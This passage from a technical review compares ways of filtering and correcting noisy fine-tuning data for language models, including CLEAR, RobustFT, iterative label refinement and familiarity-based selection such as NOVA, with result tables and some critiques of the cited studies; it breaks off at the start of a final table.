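Deleting a pair discards its prompt along with its target response, and removing every pair that scores below the median also discards many good ones. CLEAR therefore has a second stage to replace bad target responses while keeping their prompts.

### How CLEAR replaces a response

The model fine-tuned on the high-scoring half first writes a new response to every prompt in the original dataset. The base model then reads the prompt, the original target and the new response, and judges which response is better. It is instructed to consider factors such as accuracy, completeness and relevance, explain its reasoning briefly, and choose one of the two responses or a tie.

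BSDetector turns this judgement into a score between 0 and 1 for the confidence that the new response is better. If the score is above 0.8, the new response replaces the target. With the NLI values from the bridge example, the score can exceed 0.8 only if at least four of the five sampled verdicts favour the new response. If exactly four do, the model must also confirm its verdict in both follow-up questions. The developer then fine-tunes again on the updated dataset.

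*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* gives three examples from DROP. The first target scored 0.91, so it stayed. The second scored 0.41, and the judge's confidence that the new response was better was 0.82, so the new response replaced it. The third scored 0.03, but the judge's confidence in the new response was only 0.21, so the pipeline deleted the pair. The second pair's 0.82 was barely high enough. If one sampled verdict had gone the other way, it could have dropped by 0.14, and the pipeline would have deleted that pair too.

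If the filter removes a good pair by mistake, the method never restores it in its original form. When the tuned model writes the same correct answer as the target, the judge should call a tie, and the pair stays deleted. Yet the agreement is fairly strong evidence that the target was right, because the tuned model did not train on that pair. Chen and Mueller did not try restoring such pairs, which would be a simple improvement.

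### What correction adds to filtering

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the same models and datasets as before.

| Dataset and model | Filtering alone | Filtering and correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Llama-2 | 59.86 | 71.44 | +11.6 |
| SQuAD, GPT-3.5 | 81.51 | 81.90 | +0.4 |
| Emails, Llama-2 | 49.67 | 52.33 | +2.7 |
| Emails, GPT-3.5 | 46.67 | 56.33 | +9.7 |
| DROP, Llama-2 | 47.40 | 50.50 | +3.1 |
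| DROP, GPT-3.5 | 71.70 | 73.00 | +1.3 |

Correction raised accuracy in all six cases, which would happen by chance about one time in 64 if correction had no effect. Only two gains, Llama-2's on SQuAD and GPT-3.5's on emails, are larger than the rough margins of error for these test sets.

The corrected dataset is also larger than the filtered one, because it contains the high-scoring pairs and every pair with an accepted replacement. Chen and Mueller do not report how many replacements the judge accepted, and they did not test adding back the same number of deleted pairs unedited. Some of the gain may therefore come from having more examples. Correction also takes much more work than filtering, since it needs a second round of fine-tuning, a new response to every prompt and several judgements of each response.

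### When the untuned model writes the replacements

The tuned model writes the replacements because it has learned the task from the filtered data. To test whether this matters, Chen and Mueller repeated the procedure with untuned GPT-3.5 writing them instead. GPT-3.5 was still the judge, and the accuracies below are for GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Training data | SQuAD | Emails | DROP |
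|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, no replacements | 81.51 | 46.67 | 71.70 |
| Replacements by the untuned model | 77.80 | 6.00 | 63.00 |
| Replacements by the tuned model | 81.90 | 56.33 | 73.00 |

Correction with the untuned writer did worse than filtering alone on all three datasets. On emails, accuracy was 6.0%, compared with 56.33% with the tuned writer. GPT-3.5 had scored 23.25% without fine-tuning, so training on these replacements made it much worse. Every response was valid JSON, so malformed JSON did not cause the low accuracy.

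Chen and Mueller do not explain the collapse, but the task's conventions may explain it. An untuned model might ignore the dataset's fixed themes and describe the email accurately in its own words, such as "a request to move Thursday's budget meeting". A judge that assesses accuracy and completeness could confidently prefer this description, and would be right by those criteria. But the test accepts only exact matches, so a model that learned to write such descriptions would fail on almost every email.

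The replacement rule would make the problem worse. When the untuned model follows the convention, its response tends to match the target, so there is no basis for the judge to prefer it. The responses chosen as replacements are those that differ from the target, so they would break the convention more often than the untuned model's responses usually do. This could explain why the fine-tuned model performed worse than the untuned one.

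The judge may also have overwritten high-scoring targets. The published procedure does not clearly rule this out, because it generates a new response for every prompt and does not explicitly limit replacement to low-scoring pairs. If all the high-scoring targets had survived, at least half of the training data would have come from the original dataset, and most of it would have followed the convention. A model trained on that mixture would probably get more than 6% right.

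### Why a confident judge can be wrong

A high confidence threshold does not solve this problem. BSDetector's score depends mostly on whether the judge repeats its verdict, and a judge with a fixed bias will give the same verdict every time.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists three known biases in language models that compare responses: they may favour a response because of its position, because it is longer, or because they wrote it. A developer can reduce the position bias by running each comparison in both orders, which Chen and Mueller do not mention doing. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that a judge gave high scores to responses with real mistakes because the responses were easy to follow, and marked down correct responses for minor matters of style.

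*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured models' preference for their own answers on questions with known solutions. Eleven models compared their answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was usually right when it preferred its own answer. On mathematics problems where only one of the two solutions was correct, it was right about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own solution was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU. The overall record looks good because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the problem.

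*UDA* (2025) found that judges' preference for their own answers ranged from −38% to +90% on one set of prompts, so some judges underrate their own answers. CLEAR's judge normally assesses the writing of the tuned model, which is closely related to it. In the test with the untuned writer, the judge assessed its own writing.

### RobustFT

RobustFT, the repair method of Luo and colleagues, generates new targets without using a judge to compare them with the old ones. It first applies the agreement check described earlier, in which a pair counts as clean and keeps its target if that target matches both the model's direct answer and its reasoned one.

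For each remaining pair, RobustFT finds the clean pairs with the most similar prompts and gives them to the model as examples while it answers the question again. Three to five examples worked best. The same model, now instructed to act as a reviewer, combines this answer with the earlier reasoned one to make a new target. The reviewer is not given the original target, so any useful content in it is lost.

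RobustFT then discards the half of the new targets with the highest uncertainty scores and fine-tunes on the rest together with the clean pairs. The score is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the answer that the model wrote when shown the clean examples. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. The target comes from the reviewer, so it may differ from the answer the model was confident in.

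The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. SelfLabel is a baseline that appears to train on the model's own answers instead of the dataset's targets, since its score is the same at every noise rate.

| Dataset | Untuned | SelfLabel | RobustFT, 30% noise | RobustFT, 50% noise | RobustFT, 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 82.1 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 |
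| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| DROP | 87.2 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 76.2 |

RobustFT beat plain fine-tuning on the same noisy data by 5 to 42 points, but this is an easy comparison because plain fine-tuning usually made the model worse. On PubMedQA with 70% noise, Luo and colleagues report a 129% relative improvement over plain fine-tuning, while the gain over the untuned model was 3 points. Across all 15 cases, RobustFT beat the untuned model by 0.7 to 8.9 points, or 2.9 on average.

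The results on financial news (FPB) are the least reliable. A second table in the same paper gives 73.2 instead of 76.2 at 70% noise, which would put RobustFT below the untuned model. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on FPB was 91.8% at 30% noise, 80.8% at 50% and 87.7% at 70%, and there is no obvious reason for it to rise between 50% and 70%.

Luo and colleagues also removed one component at a time.

| Version | MMLU, 30% noise | MMLU, 70% noise | ARC, 30% noise | ARC, 70% noise |
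|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.2 | 67.6 | 84.9 | 84.1 |
| No selection by surprise | 65.7 | 64.6 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| No agreement check | 65.3 | 64.9 | 82.7 | 82.2 |
| No reviewer | 68.0 | 67.1 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| No similar clean examples | 67.7 | 67.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| No reasoned answer | 67.4 | 66.9 | 84.1 | 83.6 |

Selection by surprise mattered about as much as the agreement check. Without it, most or all of the gain over the untuned model disappeared. The components that improve the writing of new targets added only 0.1 to 0.8 points each, so deciding which targets to trust matters more here than writing them well. On MMLU, accuracy peaked when RobustFT kept 40 to 50% of the new targets, which suggests that the best of them were useful.

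RobustFT cannot teach a model much that is new. It keeps a dataset's target only if the target matches the model's own answer, and the model writes all the other targets. The model therefore learns little from the dataset's targets, which may also be why RobustFT lost only 0.6 points on MMLU as noise rose from 30% to 70%.

### Iterative label refinement

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained a larger model on target responses that a small model wrote for school mathematics problems, database queries and general instructions. The small model's errors were systematic, unlike random swaps, and more like those of a weak annotator.

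Their method splits the dataset in two and fine-tunes one model on each half. Each model then writes new responses for the half it did not train on, because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its training pairs. A judge compares the old and new responses, and the new one replaces the old if the judge prefers it. At most 15% of the responses change in each round, starting with those where the judge is most confident. The researchers then fine-tune the base model from scratch on the updated dataset, so that it does not inherit errors from an earlier model's weights.

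In one setting, a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Accuracy was 36.5% after the first round, 37.4% after the second, 38.5% after the third and 37.9% after the fourth. With direct preference optimisation, which uses the judge's preferences to train the model instead of changing the data, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 34.1% over the same four rounds.

Ye and colleagues also replaced 15% of the targets in each round without using a judge, and performance fell on every task. Their judge was a small model that made many mistakes, but they had trained it to pick correct reference answers over worse ones. It therefore added some knowledge from outside the noisy dataset, unlike CLEAR's judge.

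They repeated the experiment with people, who wrote 1,000 responses in one to two minutes each. When asked to explain the concept of a random forest, one worker described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker chose to replace this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. In each of two rounds, the workers preferred the model's response with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the prompts.

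### How accurate the judge has to be

Ye and colleagues write that the data will improve as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. This is true only if the new responses are right at least as often as the old ones. Consider the pairs in which exactly one of the two responses is right. Let $a$ be the share in which the new one is right, and $g$ the probability that the judge picks the right one. The judge adds a right answer in a share $ag$ of these pairs and destroys one in a share $(1-a)(1-g)$, so the net improvement is

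$$ag - (1-a)(1-g) = a + g - 1.$$

Correction helps only if $g$ is greater than $1-a$. Replacing every target without a judge gives a net improvement of $a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$, so using the judge is better only if $g$ is greater than $a$.

The table assumes that the writer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the target is.

| Noise in the data | $a$ | Accuracy needed to beat leaving the data alone | Accuracy needed to beat replacing everything |
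|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 83% | 17% |
| 20% | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 20% | 80% |

In a dataset with few errors, when a model's replacement answer disagrees with the original, the replacement is usually the wrong one. Even a fairly good judge will then accept enough wrong replacements to make the data worse. This is a reason to correct only low-scoring pairs, where errors in the original should be more common. Judges that favour their own answers are also a risk. A judge that accepts 95% of its right answers and 86% of its wrong ones does little better than replacing everything.

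Weak models can also make too many changes. In *ARHN* (2026), which corrects training data for search engines, an 8-billion-parameter model relabelled an average of 3.1 passages per query from irrelevant to relevant, compared with 1.6 for a 32-billion-parameter model. The extra changes could make the data worse.

### Where new information comes from

SelfLabel, in which a model mostly copies its own answers into its training data, ended slightly below the untuned model on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, FPB, it gained 7.3 points and beat RobustFT at the two higher noise rates. Perhaps the model could already classify the news and training only made it more consistent.

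Copying can also narrow what a model does well. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic mathematics data. The model improved at some skills it already had, such as solving problems about money, and got worse at some it was weak in, such as algebra. Chen and Mueller suggest repeating CLEAR's cycle of training and correction, but acknowledge that this could amplify biases in the data.

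Correction can add information when the model writing the corrections has learned from the rest of the dataset. CLEAR's tuned model had learned the email conventions from the high-scoring pairs and could apply them to prompts with bad targets. This probably explains most of the difference between 56.33% and 6.0%.

Extra computation can also help, even without outside knowledge. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model answered hard questions by combining its own answers to easier parts. On tasks in Bash, a command-line language, 91% of these combined answers were correct in the first round, compared with 8% of direct answers. RobustFT's reasoned answers also use extra computation, though removing them lowered the score by less than a point.

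The most dependable source of new information is a check that doesn't depend on the model. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) includes a test on Countdown, a number puzzle whose solutions a program can verify. Qwen2.5-7B solved 41.0% of puzzles before training and 52.9% after training on its own revised solutions. It solved 63.0% when trained only on revisions that reached the right answer. Training on correct first attempts gave 55.2%, so both revising and checking helped.

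There is no such program for open-ended responses, so developers often use another model. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rework pairs that it had rated as uninformative, simple or commonplace, though such pairs may still be correct. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
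|---|---|---|
| All low-scoring pairs, unedited | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random selection of low-scoring pairs, unedited | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Low-scoring pairs rewritten one by one | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Pairs combined, checked and repaired | 52.2 | 57.4 |

Rewriting pairs one by one did about 2 points worse than using a random selection of unedited pairs. The full method did much better. It merged material from several pairs, checked each result against a list of criteria and tried up to twice more to fix any that failed. But when the researchers inspected 30 results by hand, only 18 had faithful and consistent answers, and only 14 met all five of their criteria.

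Cayir and colleagues report better results from rewriting single responses. One model repeatedly rewrites a response, compares each new version with the previous one, and stops when it no longer prefers the new one. Without the comparison, responses tended to get longer but not better. GPT-4 compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the final versions with the same model trained on the originals, and preferred the former's output 70% of the time. But GPT-4 may favor the same style as the model that compared the versions, and *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* found no judge model that made repeated refinement worthwhile across different kinds of task.

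A developer can also pay people to correct a small share of the targets. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested this in reinforcement learning, where a model's wrong answers to its own training questions were the main cause of collapse. Correcting a limited number of these answers helped far more when the researchers chose the ones whose correction would most change the training signal than when they chose at random. The best selection method in that test required already knowing the right answers, so a developer would have to estimate which corrections matter most.

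## Does a low score mean the response is wrong, or only unfamiliar to the model?

In the bridge example, observed consistency was equally low whether the model had a settled answer that contradicted the target or was guessing. A low score can therefore mean that the target is wrong or that the model never learned the fact.

| | The model knows the right answer | The model does not know it |
|---|---|---|
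| The target is right | Samples agree with the target: high score | Samples scatter: low score |
| The target is wrong | Samples agree with one another and contradict the target: low score | Samples scatter: low score |

Three of the four combinations usually produce a low score, and one of the three is a perfectly good pair. (The table leaves out wrong answers that the model repeats every time, which can score high.)

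A correct response can be unfamiliar to the model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2 thousands of factual questions before fine-tuning it. When asked who founded Science of Mind, the model reliably gave the right answer, Ernest Holmes. When asked where Benedict is located, it named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas instead of the right answer, Hubbard County.

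Suppose a dataset gives the wrong founder for Science of Mind and the right county, Hubbard County, for Benedict. Observed consistency is again 0.08 for both. If, for each pair, the model answers "incorrect" to one follow-up question and "not sure" to the other, both pairs score $0.7 \times 0.08 + 0.3 \times 0.25 \approx 0.13$. Ideally, the model would answer "incorrect" twice about the founder and "not sure" twice about the county. The scores would then be 0.06 and 0.21, which are still so close that almost any cut-off would remove both pairs.

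A wrong county would score about the same as the right one, because the model hasn't learned which is correct. The filter therefore can't pick out errors among facts the model hasn't learned, and can only remove correct and incorrect responses together.

Gekhman and colleagues' model never gave the right answer to 36% of the questions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 such question-answer pairs, and 10% of the targets are wrong, spread evenly across known and unknown facts. A filter that removes every pair the model does not know or disagrees with would remove 360 pairs about unknown facts and 64 wrong pairs about known facts. That includes all 100 wrong targets, but also 324 correct ones, or 76% of the pairs removed.

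A low score is better evidence of an error when the prompt contains the answer, because the model needs little stored knowledge to respond. This is the case for two of CLEAR's three datasets, which test reading comprehension.

### What training on unknown facts does

Removing correct but unfamiliar pairs may still be worthwhile. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by sorting facts by how often the model's answers matched the true one. They asked each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

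| Category | Right at temperature 0 | Right at temperature 0.5 | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never | Sometimes | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never | Never | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

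An answer counted as right only if it matched the true answer exactly. In a hand check of 100 answers that failed this test, 90 were wrong. The other 10 were paraphrases of the true answer, or were either more specific or less specific than it.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When accuracy on a development set peaked, after five to ten passes over the data, the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model had memorised all the facts, and the unknown ones had clearly harmed its performance.

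The harm was close to linear. Test accuracy, in per cent, roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and the other two terms count the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost about 4.2 points. In the actual run with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The test questions shared no people or places with the training set, so the model was failing on other facts. The damage even reached kinds of question that it had not trained on. Learning where obscure towns are made it worse at naming the founders of companies.

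Next, they trained on one category at a time, with 6,142 examples in each set. The last column shows accuracy on test questions whose answers the model had known best before training.

| Training facts | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Highly known test facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
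| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

Training worked best on facts that the model got right only some of the time. It gave 69.9% accuracy on similar test questions, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions.

This can be a problem for a filter that keeps the highest scores. If a confidence score ranked these categories perfectly, keeping the top half would retain nearly all the highly known and maybe known facts, which is a good choice. Keeping only the top quarter would leave mostly highly known facts, and that set did worse than the unfiltered data when training stopped at the right time.

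Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping the unknown facts but changing their targets to "I don't know". In the half-unknown set, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and stayed there regardless of training length. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so its right answers fell from 43.0% of all questions to about 36%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

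They compared their categories with P(True), the self-assessment score similar to BSDetector's second signal. When P(True) labelled a similar share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model answered many more of those questions correctly than it did for the facts their categories labelled unknown. This means the model already knew many of the facts P(True) labelled unknown. In this setting at least, sampling measured familiarity better than self-reflection did.

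The study used one model and short factual answers, and every target was true. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts because a false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would mostly overwrite something the model already knew, which differs from learning something new. Their results show the effect of training on unfamiliar facts, but not whether wrong ones do more harm.

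### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Training on unknown facts may cause hallucinations by teaching the model to guess or by making it forget facts it knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that forgetting is the main cause. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts in the training set, it stayed at about 96%. Accuracy on maybe known facts, which the model knew less securely, fell further, from about 64% to 43%.

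To find the cause, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. A million invented facts with realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, whereas a million with random labels cut it by no more than 4. The names should not have mattered so much if the model had only been learning to guess or running out of capacity.

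A smaller test used 10,000 facts and invented names that were realistic to different degrees. The losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, increasing with the similarity between the invented and real names inside the untrained model.

A simple model of memory accounts for this. The network stores each name as a vector $k$, called a key, and links it to a direction $u$ that stands for an answer. When training teaches that a new place $j$ has answer $a$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old place $h$ changes by

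$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The first bracket is how hard training pushes towards the new answer. The second is how similar the two names are, which determines how much of that push reaches the old fact. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also moves Milan a little towards Greece.

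This formula does not depend on whether a response is true, so training on a correct fact about an unfamiliar town does as much damage to the model's answers to similar questions as training on an invented one. This is the best argument for removing unfamiliar pairs even when the score does not show whether they are correct.

However, it also suggests ways to prevent the damage without deleting anything. The first remedy is to update only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and freeze the rest. The 1.5B model then learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and it kept 93% of the held-out ones. (An appendix contradicts this in part: it describes updating all the attention weights as insufficient, and says that only one type of attention matrix should change.)

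The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts. The developer saves a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then adds a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities drift from the copy's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}.$$

With this penalty, the model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary training, and lost about 2 points on the held-out facts instead of 15. Penalising changes in the weights themselves was much less effective.

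Kaplan and colleagues also tested both remedies on 15,000 pairs from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. The middle column gives the share of 200 instructions on which a judge model rated the response above a reference response, with ties counting half. The last column gives accuracy on facts the model could already recall reliably before training.

| Training | Preferred responses | Known facts at the end |
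|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary training did little harm here. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, a loss of about six of the 229 test facts. It had first risen to 86.9% after three passes, so stopping early would have avoided the loss, as it did for Gekhman and colleagues.

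### Choosing familiar pairs on purpose

If unfamiliar pairs do harm, a developer can select familiar ones directly. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, a method that does this for whole instruction datasets. The base model writes ten responses to each prompt at temperature 0.7, and NOVA takes two measurements.

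The first is how widely the responses spread. NOVA represents each response by the model's internal state at its last token, a vector with $d$ numbers, and computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the ten vectors. The spread is

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \tfrac{d}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1),$$

which is the entropy of a bell-shaped distribution with that covariance. It is low when the responses mean much the same thing. (Ten vectors can't fill a space with thousands of dimensions, so the determinant is strictly zero, and a working version has to adjust the formula, for instance by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$.)

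The second measurement is the share of responses that mean the same as the target. NOVA groups the responses by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and finds the group that best matches the target. If that group holds $k$ of the ten responses, then

$$F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k}{10}, \qquad F_{\text{familiarity}} = \frac{F_{\text{res}}}{F_{\text{ins}}}.$$

$F_{\text{res}}$ is similar to observed consistency but stricter. The spread could distinguish a settled answer from a guess, which BSDetector cannot do. But in the cases that matter here, no response matches the target, so $F_{\text{res}}$ and the ratio are both zero whatever the spread. The wrong founder and the right county would again get the same score.

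Selecting by familiarity alone produced poor training data, so Si and colleagues added a quality model. They trained it on 3,751 pairs that language experts had revised, using the amount of revision as the measure of quality. NOVA ranks all the candidate pairs by familiarity and by quality, averages the two ranks, and keeps the top 5, 10 or 15%.

The table gives scores for Llama-3-8B after training on Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of 52,002 prompts with responses by GPT-4. The biography score is the percentage of claims in biographies the model writes that are supported by a reference source. MT-Bench is a set of 80 varied requests, and GPT-4 grades the responses, here out of 100.

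| Training data | Biography facts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by familiarity and quality | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Top 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by quality alone | 43.7 | 65.2 |

Selecting data by familiarity alone produced the model that wrote the most accurate biographies but was by far the worst general assistant. Adding the quality model lowered factual accuracy by 5.1 points and raised the MT-Bench score by 16 points.

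The pairs at the two ends of the ranking for the original Alpaca data help explain the loss. The most familiar pair asks for a word opposite in meaning to "assured", and the target is "Doubtful". The least familiar asks for five songs for a summer night's party, and the target lists five suitable songs. Those songs surely appeared in the model's pretraining data, but the prompt has so many good answers that none of the model's ten answers matched the target. Low familiarity can therefore mean that a prompt is open-ended, and a model trained without open-ended prompts will be bad at them.

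Dropping whole pairs also discards familiar claims when a long response contains just one unfamiliar claim. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) removes individual claims instead. In its Recall Rewrite method, GPT-5-mini splits each target response into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the target without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

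They applied this to 3,468 human-written conversations and trained Qwen3-4B, whose knowledge covered 79% of the factual claims. When asked for 500 biographies, the model trained on the original targets got 36% of its claims right, and the one trained on the rewritten targets got 56% right. But the second model refused 252 requests, compared with 4 for the first, and made about half as many correct claims (2,561 against 5,061). A milder method, which deletes claims to which the model assigns a low probability in context, reached 45% with 5,043 correct claims and 3 refusals, which looks like the better tradeoff for most uses.

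In that study, training on familiar answers without checking whether they were true did not help. Replacing the targets of factual prompts with the base model's own answers gave 34%, slightly below ordinary training.

### Keeping difficult pairs on purpose

Other researchers select almost the opposite data, on the grounds that a model learns little from pairs it already handles well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define instruction-following difficulty as

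$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})}{L(\text{target})},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token, measured with the prompt in the numerator and without it in the denominator. If the prompt cuts the loss from 4 to 1, the difficulty is 0.25, and the model evidently already knows how to get from the prompt to the target. If the prompt cuts it only from 4 to 3.6, the difficulty is 0.9. Above 1, the prompt makes the target less likely, which suggests that the two do not belong together. The method discards those pairs and keeps the most difficult of the rest. The strawberry translation from the start would probably score near or above 1.

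Dividing by the response's loss without the prompt matters because high loss by itself picks out any unusual text, including obscure facts and nonsense. When Li and colleagues selected pairs only for high loss, the resulting models did much worse than one trained on all the data.

A LLaMA-7B model trained on the most difficult 5% of Alpaca beat the model trained on all of it. Human judges preferred its responses on 49 of 100 prompts, preferred the other model's on 26 and called 25 ties. Training on the least difficult pairs produced the worst model of any selection method compared. The difficult prompts were mostly requests for stories, lists and explanations, while the easy ones were requests to rewrite or edit a sentence. Long responses probably also score as more difficult, because most words in a story depend more on the preceding words than on the prompt.

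These easy pairs look much like the pairs that NOVA ranks as familiar, and both studies found that a model trained mainly on them makes a poor assistant. The disagreement with NOVA is smaller than it seems, because the evidence for difficult pairs comes mainly from judges comparing chat responses, while the evidence for familiar pairs comes from checking facts. Training on difficult pairs had mixed effects on knowledge tests. Compared with training on everything, it lowered LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 41.7% to 36.5%, while a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 gained 1.6 points.

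Si and colleagues tested selecting data by instruction-following difficulty, and the result slightly weakens the case for familiarity. Training on the most difficult 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 raised biography accuracy from 41.9% to 46.7%, more than half of NOVA's gain, although selecting by difficulty does not target familiar facts. A smaller training set contains fewer new facts to memorise, which may explain much of the improvement. Training on a random 5% would have tested this, but their main comparison does not include it.

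*Low-Confidence Gold* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups Alpaca's prompts by topic and trains a small classifier on the most typical prompts in each group. It then keeps the prompt-response pairs whose group the classifier predicts with a confidence below 0.7. In the paper's formula, the classifier reads only the prompt, so changing the responses would not change which pairs are kept. The classifier's confidence therefore doesn't measure whether a response is correct, and the paper is not the direct argument against confidence filtering that its title suggests.

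The chosen pairs still trained better chat models. With 6,000 of them, Mistral-7B scored 5.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 4.31 with 6,000 random pairs and 4.02 with all 52,000. The corresponding best scores for Llama-3-8B were 4.96, 3.91 and 3.72. The other benchmarks are less useful for Llama-3 because the paper's random-selection results for it are identical to Mistral's on all four, which looks like a copying error. The MT-Bench gains suggest that prompts that span more than one topic are worth keeping, but they don't show whether to keep a target that contradicts what the model has learned.

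In classification, low confidence in the answer itself can mark useful examples. *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) trains models to detect hateful memes and gives special attention to those where the model's confidence is below 60%. One harmless example contained words that usually signal an attack, and one hateful example made sense only with background knowledge. Training on such cases teaches a model the boundary between harmless and hateful memes. But a mislabelled meme would also tend to get low confidence, so this approach depends on fairly clean labels.

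### Separating disagreement from doubt

A filter could keep more of the difficult pairs by checking how confident the model is when it disagrees. *FINER* (2026) does this for image descriptions. Its dataset needs phrases that do not match the picture, but a model sometimes judges that a phrase does match. If the model's probabilities are concentrated on that judgment, the phrase is probably a mistake and another model writes a new one, but if they are spread out, the phrase stays as a hard but valid example.

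To set the boundary, an annotator checks disputed phrases ten at a time, starting with those the model is most certain about, and stops when a batch contains no mistakes. Ten is a small sample, so if one phrase in ten were still wrong, the annotator would find no mistakes in a batch about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$).

The same rule would work with BSDetector's five samples. The filter would remove a pair only if all five samples agree and contradict the target, and the developer could decide separately whether to keep unfamiliar pairs. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, removing only confident disagreements would remove 64 wrong targets and no right ones, leaving 36 wrong targets among 936 pairs, or 3.8% noise. Real models are sometimes confidently wrong, so the actual result would be worse.

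The rule depends on the model's certainty reflecting how likely it is to be right, so calibration matters more here than it does for a simple ranking. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) found that calibrating a classifier helped error detectors tell mislabelled examples from correct ones in rare classes. Another way of adjusting the probabilities did not help.

### Which pairs to drop for which purpose

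How best to treat unfamiliar pairs depends on what the training is for. No study has compared these rules across purposes, so the table is an inference from the experiments above.

| Purpose | Pairs to keep | Pairs to drop or change |
|---|---|---|
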